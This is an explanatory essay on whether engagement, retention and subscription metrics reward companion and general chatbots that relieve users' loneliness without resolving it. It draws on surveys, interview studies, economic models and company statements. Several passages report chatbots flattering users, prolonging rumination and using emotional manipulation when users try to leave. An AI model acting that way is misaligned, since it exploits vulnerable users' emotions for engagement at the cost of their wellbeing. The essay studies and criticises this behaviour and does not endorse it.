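# Do engagement and subscription metrics reward chatbots that leave users' needs unmet?

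## How chatbots earn money and what their makers measure

Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have used chatbots to write emails and look things up, and also to talk about loneliness, grief and quarrels at home. Some use companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies sell for an ongoing relationship. Others confide in general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The companies behind these products track how long people talk, whether they come back and whether they keep paying. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it wanted to avoid business incentives leading AI systems to exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue.

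A hypothetical user, Ruth, has moved to a new city for work, knows nobody there, and pays $10 a month for a chatbot. Her March could go well in two ways. In one, she talks to the chatbot for forty minutes a night, thirty nights in a row, and goes to bed feeling less alone. In the other, she talks to it for six nights, follows its suggestion to try a choir, makes a friend there, and cancels her subscription.

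Most companies track their products' use and income on a dashboard, a screen of charts. On the dashboard at Ruth's company, the March with nightly chats looks far better than the other March. The dashboard shows twenty hours of conversation instead of four, thirty active days instead of six, and a renewal instead of a cancellation, but it doesn't record the friend.

### The measures

The usual measures are these, with figures from an invented app.

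| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Time from opening the chat to leaving it | Ruth opens the app at 9:00 and leaves at 9:40: 40 minutes |
| Active users | People who use the product at least once in a day, week or month | 300,000 people open the app at least once in March: 300,000 monthly active users |
| Retention | Share of users still active, or still paying, after a stated time | Of 1,000 people who joined on March 1, 200 are still active on March 31: 20% |
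| Churn | Share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period | Of 1,000 subscribers, 100 cancel during March: 10% |
| Conversion | Share of free users who take a paid plan | Of 1,000 free users, 40 subscribe: 4% |
| Lifetime value | Total profit a company expects from one user before that user leaves for good | $6 profit a month for an expected ten months: $60 |

Session length, active users and messages sent are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a chatbot, but they can miss differences in use. In both of Ruth's Marches, her average session lasts forty minutes and she counts as one monthly active user. Only the daily count of active users differs. Companies choose the period they count over to suit their purpose. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, for example, bases its usage shares on people active in the seven days before the first of each month, so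 someone who asked for one recipe that week counts as much as someone who talked for hours every night.

Churn matters more to a company's finances because lifetime value, the total profit expected from one subscriber, depends on it. Suppose each subscriber yields a monthly profit *m* and a constant share *c* of subscribers leaves every month. After one month a share 1 − *c* remains, after two months (1 − *c*)², and so on. Lifetime value is then *m* × (1 + (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + …), which equals *m*/*c*. With a monthly profit of $6 and 10% churn, that is $60. Cutting churn to 5% doubles it to $120, with no change in price and no new customers. The formula treats all departures alike. Unless the company asks subscribers why they left, Ruth, who found a friend, counts the same as someone who found the chatbot dull or whose bank card expired.

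### Where the money comes from

The simplest arrangement is a flat subscription, in which users pay the same monthly fee however much they talk. Character.AI's paid plan costs $9.99 a month, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), a guide for advertisers. Replika offers several paid features and, in its documentation for one tier, promises "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection", according to Ruchica S in *Always There. Yours for a Subscription*. Much of the AI industry promises to save people time, according to the same article, whereas the companionship business is built on how people choose to spend it.

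Fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, according to research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. Rijo also cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which put revenue at $1.18 per download in mid-2025. Someone else has to cover the cost of chats with users who don't subscribe.

Advertisers pay for each advertisement that people see or click, and a longer conversation leaves room for more of them. Some firms now place advertisements inside chats. One of these firms, Kontext, raised $10 million for this purpose in April 2025, and the advertising exchange PubMatic opened automated buying of such slots that December. General assistants are also moving toward advertising. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data from 100,000 anonymized conversations, in which the share of work messages on consumer accounts fell steadily between July 2024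 and December 2025. Axios suggests that the shift toward personal use could help OpenAI's new advertising business.

Two other ways of charging are common in software generally. With in-app purchases, users pay once for an extra, such as a voice, an outfit for the character, or a bundle of messages. With payment by use, the bill rises with each message or minute. Developers who build on somebody else's model usually pay this way.

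Under any of these arrangements, every reply costs the company money to compute. This inference cost tends to rise as a conversation lengthens, because the model has to process the earlier messages to write the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply from Ruth's chatbot costs half a cent and that it sends sixty a night. If she uses it for thirty nights in March, the replies cost $9, leaving the company $1 of her $10. If she makes a friend and uses it for only six nights, they cost $1.80, leaving $8.20. The company therefore earns more from her in March if she makes a friend, but then it earns nothing from her in April.

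### Asking, relief and resolution

A chatbot can give users what they ask for, make them feel better, or solve their problem, and it can do any one of these without the others.

The company can read only what a user types. Ruth might ask how people make friends in a strange city, or she might just say that it has been a long day. Often a message contains no request. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages to ChatGPT into asking, doing and expressing, where expressing means sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. A chatbot can do what such a message calls for, which may be very little, without reducing the sender's trouble.

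Relief eases a bad feeling temporarily, but the need returns, whereas resolution is a lasting change that removes the need or makes it much smaller. Going to bed less lonely is relief for Ruth, while having a friend in the city would be closer to resolution. Here, an unmet need is one that remains unresolved, even if the person gets relief. Relief still has value, because a calmer Ruth may be more likely to walk into a room full of strangers, and sometimes a person only needs to get through a bad evening.

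People report relief much more readily than they report whether their needs are met. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. Those who coped by scrolling found it almost as helpful as those who coped by seeing people in person found that. If Gallup had asked only about helpfulness, the two would have looked about equally good. Yet respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, and the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. The survey cannot show that friendship caused the gap, since less lonely people may also find friends more easily.

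Researchers can get around this by measuring both how users rate a conversation when it ends and how they are doing weeks later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday and rate each conversation as it ended. They also tracked participants' psychosocial health and found no discernible benefit after four weeks. High ratings right after a conversation are therefore weak evidence of longer-term benefit.

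Companies mostly have data from the conversation itself. A transcript contains the user's request and sometimes a sign of relief, such as a warm goodnight, but the problem is usually resolved later and somewhere else. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that the company could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It proposes follow-up interviews to find out.

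### Needs that end and needs that recur

Some needs can end. A dispute with a sister gets settled, or the two stop speaking. A newcomer finds friends. Grief seldom vanishes, but for most people it stops taking up the whole day. For needs like these, a fairly clear test of a chatbot is whether the trouble ended, and whether it ended sooner or later than it would have without the chatbot. If a newcomer is still asking how to meet people after two years of nightly conversations with a chatbot, something has gone wrong, though the chatbot may not be to blame.

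The need for company and conversation recurs, as hunger does, so its return doesn't show that the last conversation failed. If an unmet need is one that persists, a need for company is always unmet, even for someone with a happy marriage and a full diary. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from a return visit. A user may come back on Tuesday because Monday's talk was good or because it left her as lonely as before, and the dashboard adds one active day in either case.

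When a need recurs, a chatbot's effect has to be judged against what the user would otherwise have done with the evening, and by whether she has more or less company over several months, counting both people and software. The answers differ from person to person. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll of American adults, one respondent described living in great isolation because of poor health and relying on AI for social needs. Using a chatbot every night may be a real improvement on that person's alternatives, but it might leave Ruth worse off, since she could go to choir practice instead.

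Her case is also mixed, as most probably are. She wants company tonight, which is a recurring need, but she also wants friends in the city, and that need can end. A chatbot that is good company in the evening could help her make friends, or it could take up the hours in which she would have met them.

### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Estimates run from 4% to 33%, largely because surveys ask different questions of different people.

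The low figures come from the United States. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 4% used them for companionship and 42% for finding information. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 did so, compared with 2% of those over 65. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

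Elon University's estimate was much higher, at 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who used a language model for amusement as a companion user. Of that group, 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. They make up about a tenth of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for emotional support. In the same group, 51% said that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 27% said their bot at times wants to keep them talking.

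The highest figures also come from broad questions. A third of the young people in Gallup's survey had used AI as a companion, and Gault adds that they reported more loneliness than the rest, though Gallup could not say which came first. Of the 2,028 British adults in one of the trials by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support at some point in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The participants had agreed to take part in a study of chatbots, which may raise these figures somewhat. Even so, the drop from 33% to 4% suggests that most users do so only occasionally and that nightly users like Ruth are a small minority. Still, 4% of British adults is about two million people.

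People who turn to AI for companionship mostly use general assistants. Of the British participants who had sought companionship or support from AI, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% an AI designed for companionship. Of Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% Character.AI. This makes the metrics harder to interpret, because a person who stops confiding in ChatGPT may well keep paying for its help with spreadsheets.

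Emotional use looks smaller still when companies count messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concern games and role-play. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages. Anthropic found that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations and that 12% of those concerned relationships, or under 1% of all conversations.

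Gottfried and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that few thought chatbots affected their happiness or their relationships. The most common answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt. Half of adults never use a chatbot, so an average over all adults is weak evidence about the few who talk to one every day.

### Three views of the metrics

One view is that the metrics reward unmet need because users stop opening the app once they are no longer lonely, so a company guided by use and renewals will drift toward chatbots that soothe users without resolving their problems. Others hold that users stay because their needs are met, since people rarely keep paying for something that doesn't help them. A third view is that the answer depends on who pays the company and for what, because an extra hour of conversation brings in advertising revenue but adds to the company's costs when users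 pay a flat fee.

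## The case that the metrics reward unmet need

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) base their theory of companion chatbots on a conflict between users and developers. People use the apps to feel less lonely, but developers need them to keep coming back, so a developer can profit by prolonging the loneliness its app is supposed to relieve. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox. The word "cruel" comes from "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for clinging to something that promises happiness but gets in its way.

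In Muldoon and Parke's account, the app affirms whatever a user confides, and she comes to rely on it to manage her moods. The relationship is one-sided, since only she can suffer from it and only the developer can change its terms. In time she may spend evenings with the app that she would have spent with people, and lose practice at those more difficult relationships. Muldoon and Parke don't think this happens to everyone, but they attribute the risk to developers' finances and human psychology, not to the failings of particular users. They base their argument on earlier studies and the apps' marketing, including Replika's appeals to lonely men, and collected no new data on users.

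Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, argue that customers of companion apps are buying continuity. They pay each month to keep a companion that already knows them, so the company earns money from their reliance itself. In November 2025 the researchers interviewed 20 long-term users recruited through Reddit. One of them, a therapist, described a change of model as a companion "being ripped out of my arms", and someone who feels that way will probably renew their subscription.

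*Social Snacks*, an essay from the American research institute Data & Society, argues that chatbots offer the taste of connection without the nourishment, and that the companies' business models reward attention, retention and subscription time. A man it calls Trevor pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and jokes that the partner he has created there is a "diet girlfriend". Another user, Ariel, likens ChatGPT to junk food that manufacturers tune to make people want more. The essay grants that chatbots help some people endure isolation, and that for many users the alternative is no company at all.

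Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, extend the charge to general assistants. They interviewed 18 Americans who already used such assistants for emotional support, and asked eight of them to keep a diary for four weeks. They conclude that the design favours a user's next interaction over her long-term well-being. One participant said that the chatbot encouraged her to dissect every conversation when she "probably could have just moved on a lot faster". Her account comes close to describing a chatbot that prolongs a need, though it comes from one person.

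### The argument in four premises

These critics write in different vocabularies, but their shared argument needs four premises.

1. When a chatbot resolves a user's need, she stops using it or uses it less.
2. Users cannot easily tell relief from resolution, so they don't abandon a chatbot that gives only relief.
3. Companies keep whatever changes raise engagement, retention and revenue.
4. Nothing else, such as competition or a good reputation, offsets this.

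If all four premises hold, products will drift toward relief even if no one at the company wants users to stay lonely.

### What a resolved need costs the company

Lifetime value is monthly profit divided by churn. Suppose that each month a user has a chance *r* of leaving because her need has gone and a chance *d* of leaving because she is dissatisfied. She never leaves for both reasons, so her total chance of leaving is *r* + *d* and she stays 1/(*r* + *d*) months on average. The table compares two imaginary chatbots, a soothing one that mostly gives relief and a resolving one that more often ends the need. All the numbers are invented. Costs are zero, so each user's $10 monthly fee is all profit.

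| | Soothing chatbot | Resolving chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of leaving because the need has gone (*r*) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Monthly chance of leaving dissatisfied (*d*) | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Average stay | 10 months | 5 months |
| Profit per user | $100 | $50 |
| Of 1,000 users, number who eventually leave with the need gone | 200 | 750 |
| Of 1,000 users, number who eventually leave dissatisfied | 800 | 250 |

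The resolving chatbot disappoints far fewer people than the soothing one but earns half as much per user. Profit per user depends on *r* and *d* only through their sum, so one more percentage point of resolved needs costs the company as much as one more point of dissatisfaction. For the soothing chatbot, either change lowers profit per user from $100 to about $91. Even a resolving chatbot that never dissatisfied anybody would earn only $67 per user, because 15% of its users would still leave each month once their needs were resolved.

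Which chatbot earns more depends on how quickly the resolving one ends users' need. If it did so for 4% of its users each month instead of 15%, it would earn $111 per user, more than the soothing one, because users would have less reason to leave in disgust and most would still be lonely the next month. In this model, then, a somewhat helpful chatbot earns more than a soothing one, but a very helpful chatbot earns less. The model also assumes that both products attract the same number of new users and that nobody who leaves ever returns or recommends the chatbot to a friend. Relaxing those assumptions would probably favour the resolving chatbot.

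### Whether a resolved need ends demand

Ruth, who cancelled once she had a friend, fits the first premise well, but people whose needs recur fit it less well. For a housebound person who wants conversation every day, *r* is close to zero whichever chatbot she chooses. In her case, critics have to argue instead that the chatbot crowds out better company, and that objection holds only if better company was available to her.

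The critics disagree about whether their argument applies to general assistants. Muldoon and Parke exclude them because, they argue, the financial incentives differ markedly from those behind companion apps. Eom and colleagues similarly distinguish Replika, whose product is companionship, from OpenAI, where companionship is a side use. Vecchione and colleagues make no such distinction, but their interviews give a reason to make one. Most of their participants came to the chatbot for work, study or planning and only gradually began to confide in it. If the chatbot resolved such a user's loneliness, the company would lose some hours of use but perhaps no revenue, since she would still use it for those tasks.

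Those hours would matter more to a company's revenue if advertisers paid for them. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about 3 cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising like that on social media could raise this fivefold. At 15 cents an hour, Ruth's twenty hours in a lonely March would bring in $3.00, compared with 60 cents for her four hours in a March when she made a friend.

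The theory of cruel companionship has a further difficulty. Muldoon and Parke argue that no companion chatbot of this generation can meet the need for human connection, because it has no real understanding, no needs of its own and no body. If they are right, even a company with perfect incentives would fail to meet that need, so the metrics would not explain the failure. Incentives can make a difference only where a better chatbot is possible. For example, a chatbot that can't be Ruth's friend could still suggest the choir, and the metrics can affect whether its makers want it to.

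### Whether users can tell relief from resolution

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge the service even afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, explains that a shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and learn what a wine is like by drinking it. But a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn whether a cheaper one would have worked.

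*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the standard theory. A seller who both diagnoses and fixes a problem can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or billing for work he never did (overcharging). *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates undertreatment with a leaking cooler in a car. The mechanic changes only the gasket, and the cooler holds for some days before leaking again. A chatbot that leaves Ruth feeling better only until the next evening provides a similarly temporary fix.

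There is good evidence that sellers of credence goods exploit their advantage. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended it. In another study, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour. These sellers offered more than the customer needed, whereas a soothing chatbot offers too little of what would help. If the chatbot company sells advertisements, the taxi is the closer parallel, because the company earns more when users take longer to get what they need.

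The cooler analogy also has a weak point. Like the customer in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, Ruth can tell whether her problem persists, but she can't tell whether she would have been less lonely by April with a different chatbot or none. The owner of a dripping cooler has one obvious person to blame, while Ruth might blame the city, her working hours or herself. A customer who can't judge the chatbot's part in her loneliness has little reason to switch.

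Sellers of credence goods don't always cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices alone can keep sellers honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike in their likely problems and in what they would pay for a solution. Once the seller has made a diagnosis, the customer must in effect be committed to him. Either the seller must be liable for doing too little, or the customer must be able to check which treatment she received. Where she can check, competition and pricing lead the seller to charge the same mark-up on every treatment, so he has no reason to favor any of them.

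A flat monthly fee breaks that last link, because the company can't charge more for resolving a need than for soothing a user. In the worked example, it makes $100 by soothing a user and $50 by resolving her need. Liability is weak as well. Eom and colleagues note that companion companies disclaim responsibility for emotional outcomes while advertising emotional connection. Still, the theory assumes that the seller knows what the customer needs and withholds it, and a chatbot company may not know whether Ruth needs a choir, a doctor or a good night's sleep. The theory of credence goods therefore helps explain why users might not punish a chatbot for giving only relief, but it doesn't show that the company is cheating.

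Interviews suggest that users are less deceived than the argument assumes. Vecchione and colleagues' participants complained that every chat ended in more questions and that the chatbot insisted on having the last word. Some wrote standing instructions telling it not to flatter them. Many kept using it, often because they lacked an alternative. One participant, for example, said they couldn't pay $200 for therapy. Eom and colleagues also found people who could name the harms but kept using the apps. The argument can still hold, because a user who sees the problem but has no alternative renews just as reliably as one who doesn't see it.

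However, both teams recruited current chatbot users, so people who had cancelled because they found a friend or lost patience were unlikely to take part. Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and self-selected. They also report that for most participants the chatbot filled gaps in other support rather than replacing it. Those participants' unmet needs may reflect the price of therapy more than the chatbot's design.

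Attachment can also keep people using a chatbot. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. A user who feels that close loses a relationship as well as a service when she leaves. De Freitas also describes an experiment in which a companion eased loneliness each day for a week, but the benefits did not build up. Each session could therefore seem to work while the user's need stayed the same.

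### How a product can drift without anyone intending it

Suppose the product team at Ruth's company runs an A/B test of two versions of the chatbot, each given to 1,000 new subscribers. The first ends a sad conversation with reassurance and a gentle question. The second ends it by suggesting that the user call someone she misses. If the versions have the same rates as the soothing and resolving chatbots in the table, 900 people still subscribe to the first after a month and 800 to the second.

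The team sees that 100 users left the reassuring version and 200 left the other, so it keeps the reassuring one. It doesn't see that only 20 of the 100 left because they no longer needed help, compared with 150 of the 200. The designer who wrote the gentle question may have meant it kindly, and the analyst who read the chart may have taken retention as a sign that people were being helped. After a few dozen tests like this one, the chatbot will be much more soothing, though nobody decided that it should be. If the team asked departing users for their reasons, it would see its mistake, but the company would still make less money from the version that helped more people.

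Given this kind of process, Vecchione and colleagues would judge companies by whether they recognise and reduce their chatbots' effects on distressed users, regardless of intent. They think that companies choose some features deliberately, such as a warm tone, while others, such as sycophancy, may emerge from training, but that a company can foresee the effect on a distressed user in either case.

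Data & Society goes further and calls the craving engineered, but its evidence for that is thin. Ariel said only that ChatGPT could be manufactured the way junk food is, and she couldn't see how OpenAI makes decisions. The essay also draws on the institute's wider research into chatbots and emotional support, which includes Vecchione and colleagues' study, so it adds little independent support. An audit that De Freitas describes provides somewhat better evidence. All five companion platforms it examined used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. This shows that the apps had features that hold people back, but not how the companies chose them. Testing the premise that companies keep whatever raises the metrics requires evidence from inside the companies, which interviews with users can't provide.

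### Whether competition pushes back

Muldoon and Parke concede that a company can make money by offering something users value, which partly aligns its interests with those of its users. In their view, these interests diverge when deeper attachment keeps users subscribed but reduces their well-being. They don't estimate how often that happens, though the strength of the whole argument depends on it.

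A rival could in principle win users by helping them more. Some of the less attached users Eom and colleagues interviewed said they might switch platforms if they could take their conversation history or their companion's description with them. More invested users would find switching harder, because the company owns the infrastructure that keeps the companion recognisable.

Competition may even make matters worse, according to a mathematical model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022). In the model, joining a platform is free, and platforms earn money from the time a consumer spends on them. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service. The consumer sees these choices, then decides which platforms to join and how to divide her time among them. A more addictive service is worth less to her overall, but once she has joined, each further minute on it is worth more.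 Ichihashi and Kim suggest habit as one cause, since past use raises the amount she needs to get the same satisfaction.

Their numerical example shows how this is profitable. Spending *t* hours on a service with addictiveness *x* is worth 1 − *e*^−(*t* − *x*) to the consumer, and each hour takes the place of other activities worth 0.5. If *x* is zero, she stops after about 42 minutes, when another minute would be worth less to her than those activities, and has a net gain of 0.15. If the platform raises *x* to about 0.31, the service's value to her starts below zero and takes 18 minutes to reach zero. She now stays for a full hour and has no net gain. A platform without rivals chooses this level if she has an hour to spare, because she would refuse to join a more addictive service.

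Competition affects this result differently depending on how much time the user has. If she has plenty, competition tends to make platforms less addictive or leave them unchanged, because she can refuse a bad one and use the other. If she has so little time that she would spend all of it on even a harmless service, a single platform has no reason to be addictive, but two platforms do, because each can grow only by taking time from the other. Companion apps compete with video, games and each other for limited evening time, so the second, less hopeful case may be the relevant one.

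Ichihashi and Kim also find that limiting the total time people spend on platforms can make the platforms less addictive and leave users better off. Individual users won't achieve this by limiting their own time, because one person's limit doesn't change what the platforms do. When addictive features are expensive enough to develop, the platforms would also earn more if they all agreed to a cap.

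The model supports the critics less when users pay a flat price. If platforms charge for joining and earn nothing from time spent, they all set addictiveness to zero, because a worse service would only lower the price they could charge. But the consumer in this version knows how addictive each service is and pays once, with no monthly renewals. A real subscriber decides whether to renew after the habit has formed. If the habit influences that decision, an addictive chatbot could earn more under a flat fee too, although Ichihashi and Kim don't model this.

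The model's assumptions also don't fit well with the theory of credence goods. Its consumer knows what she is getting before she joins, whereas the buyer of a credence good can't judge what she needs. More importantly for the critics, the consumer's need never ends. She can spend more or less time on the service and gain more or less from it, but she never makes a friend and stops wanting it. The model therefore supports the claim that a company selling attention can profit from a worse product, but leaves open whether a company selling companionship by monthly subscription profits from a user who stays lonely.

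## The case that users stay because their needs are met

Chatbot companies have a simpler explanation for loyal customers, which is that the product helps them. OpenAI gives the fullest version in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), where it writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because it sees returning as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. On this account, people who get help from ChatGPT will want more of it and subscribe "for the long haul".

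The post gives examples such as preparing for a hard conversation with a boss or making sense of lab results. A person who spends ten minutes preparing for the conversation in May and five minutes on lab results in June gets what she came for and also comes back. Ruth, who cancelled after six nights because she had made a friend, would pass OpenAI's first test because she got what she came for, but fail its second because she didn't come back.

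### What companies have said since

In a March 2026 podcast interview that Stellar Moments summarises, the hosts asked Nick Turley, an OpenAI executive who has led ChatGPT, to divide 100 points among all possible metrics. He put all 100 on long-term retention, because he thinks the sign of durable value is whether people come back in three months.

When OpenAI prepared to sell advertising, it repeated its promise not to optimise for time spent and said that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged this pledge harder to keep than the others OpenAI made about advertising. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that revenue should grow with the value AI delivers. She added that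 use becomes deeper and more persistent as AI moves "from novelty to habit", which makes income more predictable. Habit and value often go together, but the company still collects the fee when they don't.

According to figures OpenAI published in October 2026, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch (Reuters report in Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This last figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since some of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway.

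Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion chatbot Replika, said in 2023 that because the company earned its money from subscriptions, it did not try to maximise engagement (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). Instead, Replika monitored whether users reported feeling happier or less lonely after a chat, and nudged them to go out and meet people. By August 2025 she described the goal as human flourishing, which includes close relationships and a sense of purpose, rather than retention (TBPN Digest, 2025). In Replika's *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026), her successor, Dmytro Klochko, promises a companion that encourages users to contact people they know.

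Flourishing is a much closer measure of whether users' needs were resolved than a return visit is. But the answers users give right after a chat mostly capture relief. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), the physician and researcher Eric Topol said of emotional support from AI that easing anxiety or depression very briefly is "not what we're after".

None of these statements shows what the companies do in practice, but the reasoning behind them is still worth considering because it challenges each of the critics' premises.

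### Dissatisfied users leave

In the example of the two chatbots, 8% of the soothing chatbot's subscribers leave dissatisfied each month. That may be too low, because subscribers can tell when they are still lonely after several months. If the rate rose to 18%, the average stay would fall from ten months to five, and the profit per user would fall from $100 to $50, the same as the resolving chatbot's. The critics' argument therefore depends on users being fairly patient with a product that isn't solving their problem.

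Users of mental health apps are not patient at all. Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, examined 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional well-being, each with at least 10,000 installations. They took their data from an independent panel of phone users instead of relying on developers. Retention figures existed for 59 of the apps. At the median app, 69% of the people who opened it on the day they installed it opened it again the next day. Only 3.9% opened it on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. (Someone who used the app on days 29 and 31 would not count on day 30, so these figures somewhat understate how many people were still using it.)

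Many of these people probably left before the app could have helped them. Self-help programmes for depression often take weeks, and Baumel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fewer than 1% of users of one such website, MoodGym, completed all its modules. Low retention here is a sign of unmet need, and a designer who persuaded more people to finish would be helping them. This is probably the best evidence on the companies' side. A team that ignored retention because critics distrust it could miss that its product was failing nearly everyone.

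Some people who stop using an app may have got what they needed from it. Breathing-exercise apps had a median retention of zero on day 30, compared with 4.7% for meditation apps. Baumel and colleagues suggest that people may stop opening a breathing app once they have learned the exercise, whereas meditation apps offer recordings that people replay. The panel data can't confirm this because they don't record how users felt. Installing a free app also takes so little effort that some people may never have meant to use it.

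Later studies leave the same uncertainty. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* (2022) cites a review of more than 100,000 health-app users, who used the apps for an average of 5.5 days, and lists boredom and having got what they needed among the possible reasons they stopped. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* (2022) reports longer use, with 37% of users in 2019 and 31% in 2020 using mental health apps for 21 days from their start date. It also mentions a mindfulness app whose returning users would open it but not do the exercises, so even good retention may not mean people are receiving the treatment.

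If staying longer helped, the people who used an app most should improve most. *A Personalized, Transdiagnostic Smartphone Intervention (Mello) Targeting Repetitive Negative Thinking* (2023) tested this in 29 young people with depression and anxiety. Seventeen were still using the app in the sixth week, which is excellent retention for the field, but the researchers found no significant association between use and change in symptoms. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate association.

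### Many needs come back

The companies' second argument is that people return because they keep having new problems. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest use of ChatGPT, at 28.1% of requests. OpenAI reports that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the broader the range of tasks they use it for.

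Entertainment is also a recurring need. Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, told CNN (2025) that he wants people to make up stories with the company's characters for fun instead of scrolling through social media. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* cites his figure of 80 minutes a day for the average user, which is more than Instagram's and slightly less than YouTube's. That time may meet the needs of users who want amusement, but perhaps not of those who came because they have nobody to talk to. The company's description of its product doesn't establish which they wanted.

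A need that ends can begin again, for example if Ruth's friend moves away or Ruth changes cities. The earlier example assumed that nobody who left ever returned. Suppose instead that a user who leaves because her need has gone comes back with chance *p*, and that each new stay is like the first. Users who leave dissatisfied still never return. Let *v* be the profit from one stay, *s* the share of departures that happen because the need has gone, and *V* the lifetime value including returns. The company earns *v* from the first stay, and then with chance *p* × *s* it has a returning user who is again worth *V*. So *V* = *v* + *p* × *s* × *V*, which gives *V* = *v*/(1 − *p* × *s*).

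For the soothing chatbot *v* is $100 and *s* is 0.2. For the resolving chatbot *v* is $50 and *s* is 0.75.

| Chance that a helped user returns (*p*) | Soothing chatbot | Resolving chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $50 |
| 0.5 | $111 | $80 |
| 0.77 | $118 | $118 |
| 0.9 | $122 | $154 |
| 1 | $125 | $200 |

Returning users help the resolving chatbot more because most of its users leave on good terms. It still earns less than the soothing chatbot unless more than about 77% of the people it helps come back and pay again (*p* > 0.77). A company that discounts future profit by 10% a year values a dollar earned three years from now at about 75 cents, so if those people took three years to return, the resolving chatbot would still earn slightly less even if all of them came back.

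Few of the troubles that bring people to a companion chatbot seem likely to recur reliably. Most people don't move to a strange city every year or two. Grief for a particular person may return on an anniversary, but seldom for long enough to justify a new subscription. Anxiety, insomnia and low mood often come in episodes, so they are more likely to bring users back, though someone whose insomnia returns may go to a doctor or try a different app. Exam nerves come back every term, but only until the student graduates.

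OpenAI's argument is plausible for ChatGPT, a general assistant, because users can return with a different problem. Someone who has sorted out a quarrel with her sister will almost certainly want help with something else within three months. The argument is considerably weaker when a company like Replika makes it.

Turley has some evidence that users who leave come back. He says ChatGPT's retention curves "smile", meaning that the share of a group still using it falls at first, then rises months later as people return. He attributes this to people taking months to discover all the ways ChatGPT can fit into their lives. That would give them a reason to return with new tasks, but it is little evidence of how many had left because ChatGPT solved their problem. A curve can also turn upwards when far fewer than 77% of leavers return.

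### Recommendations and rivals

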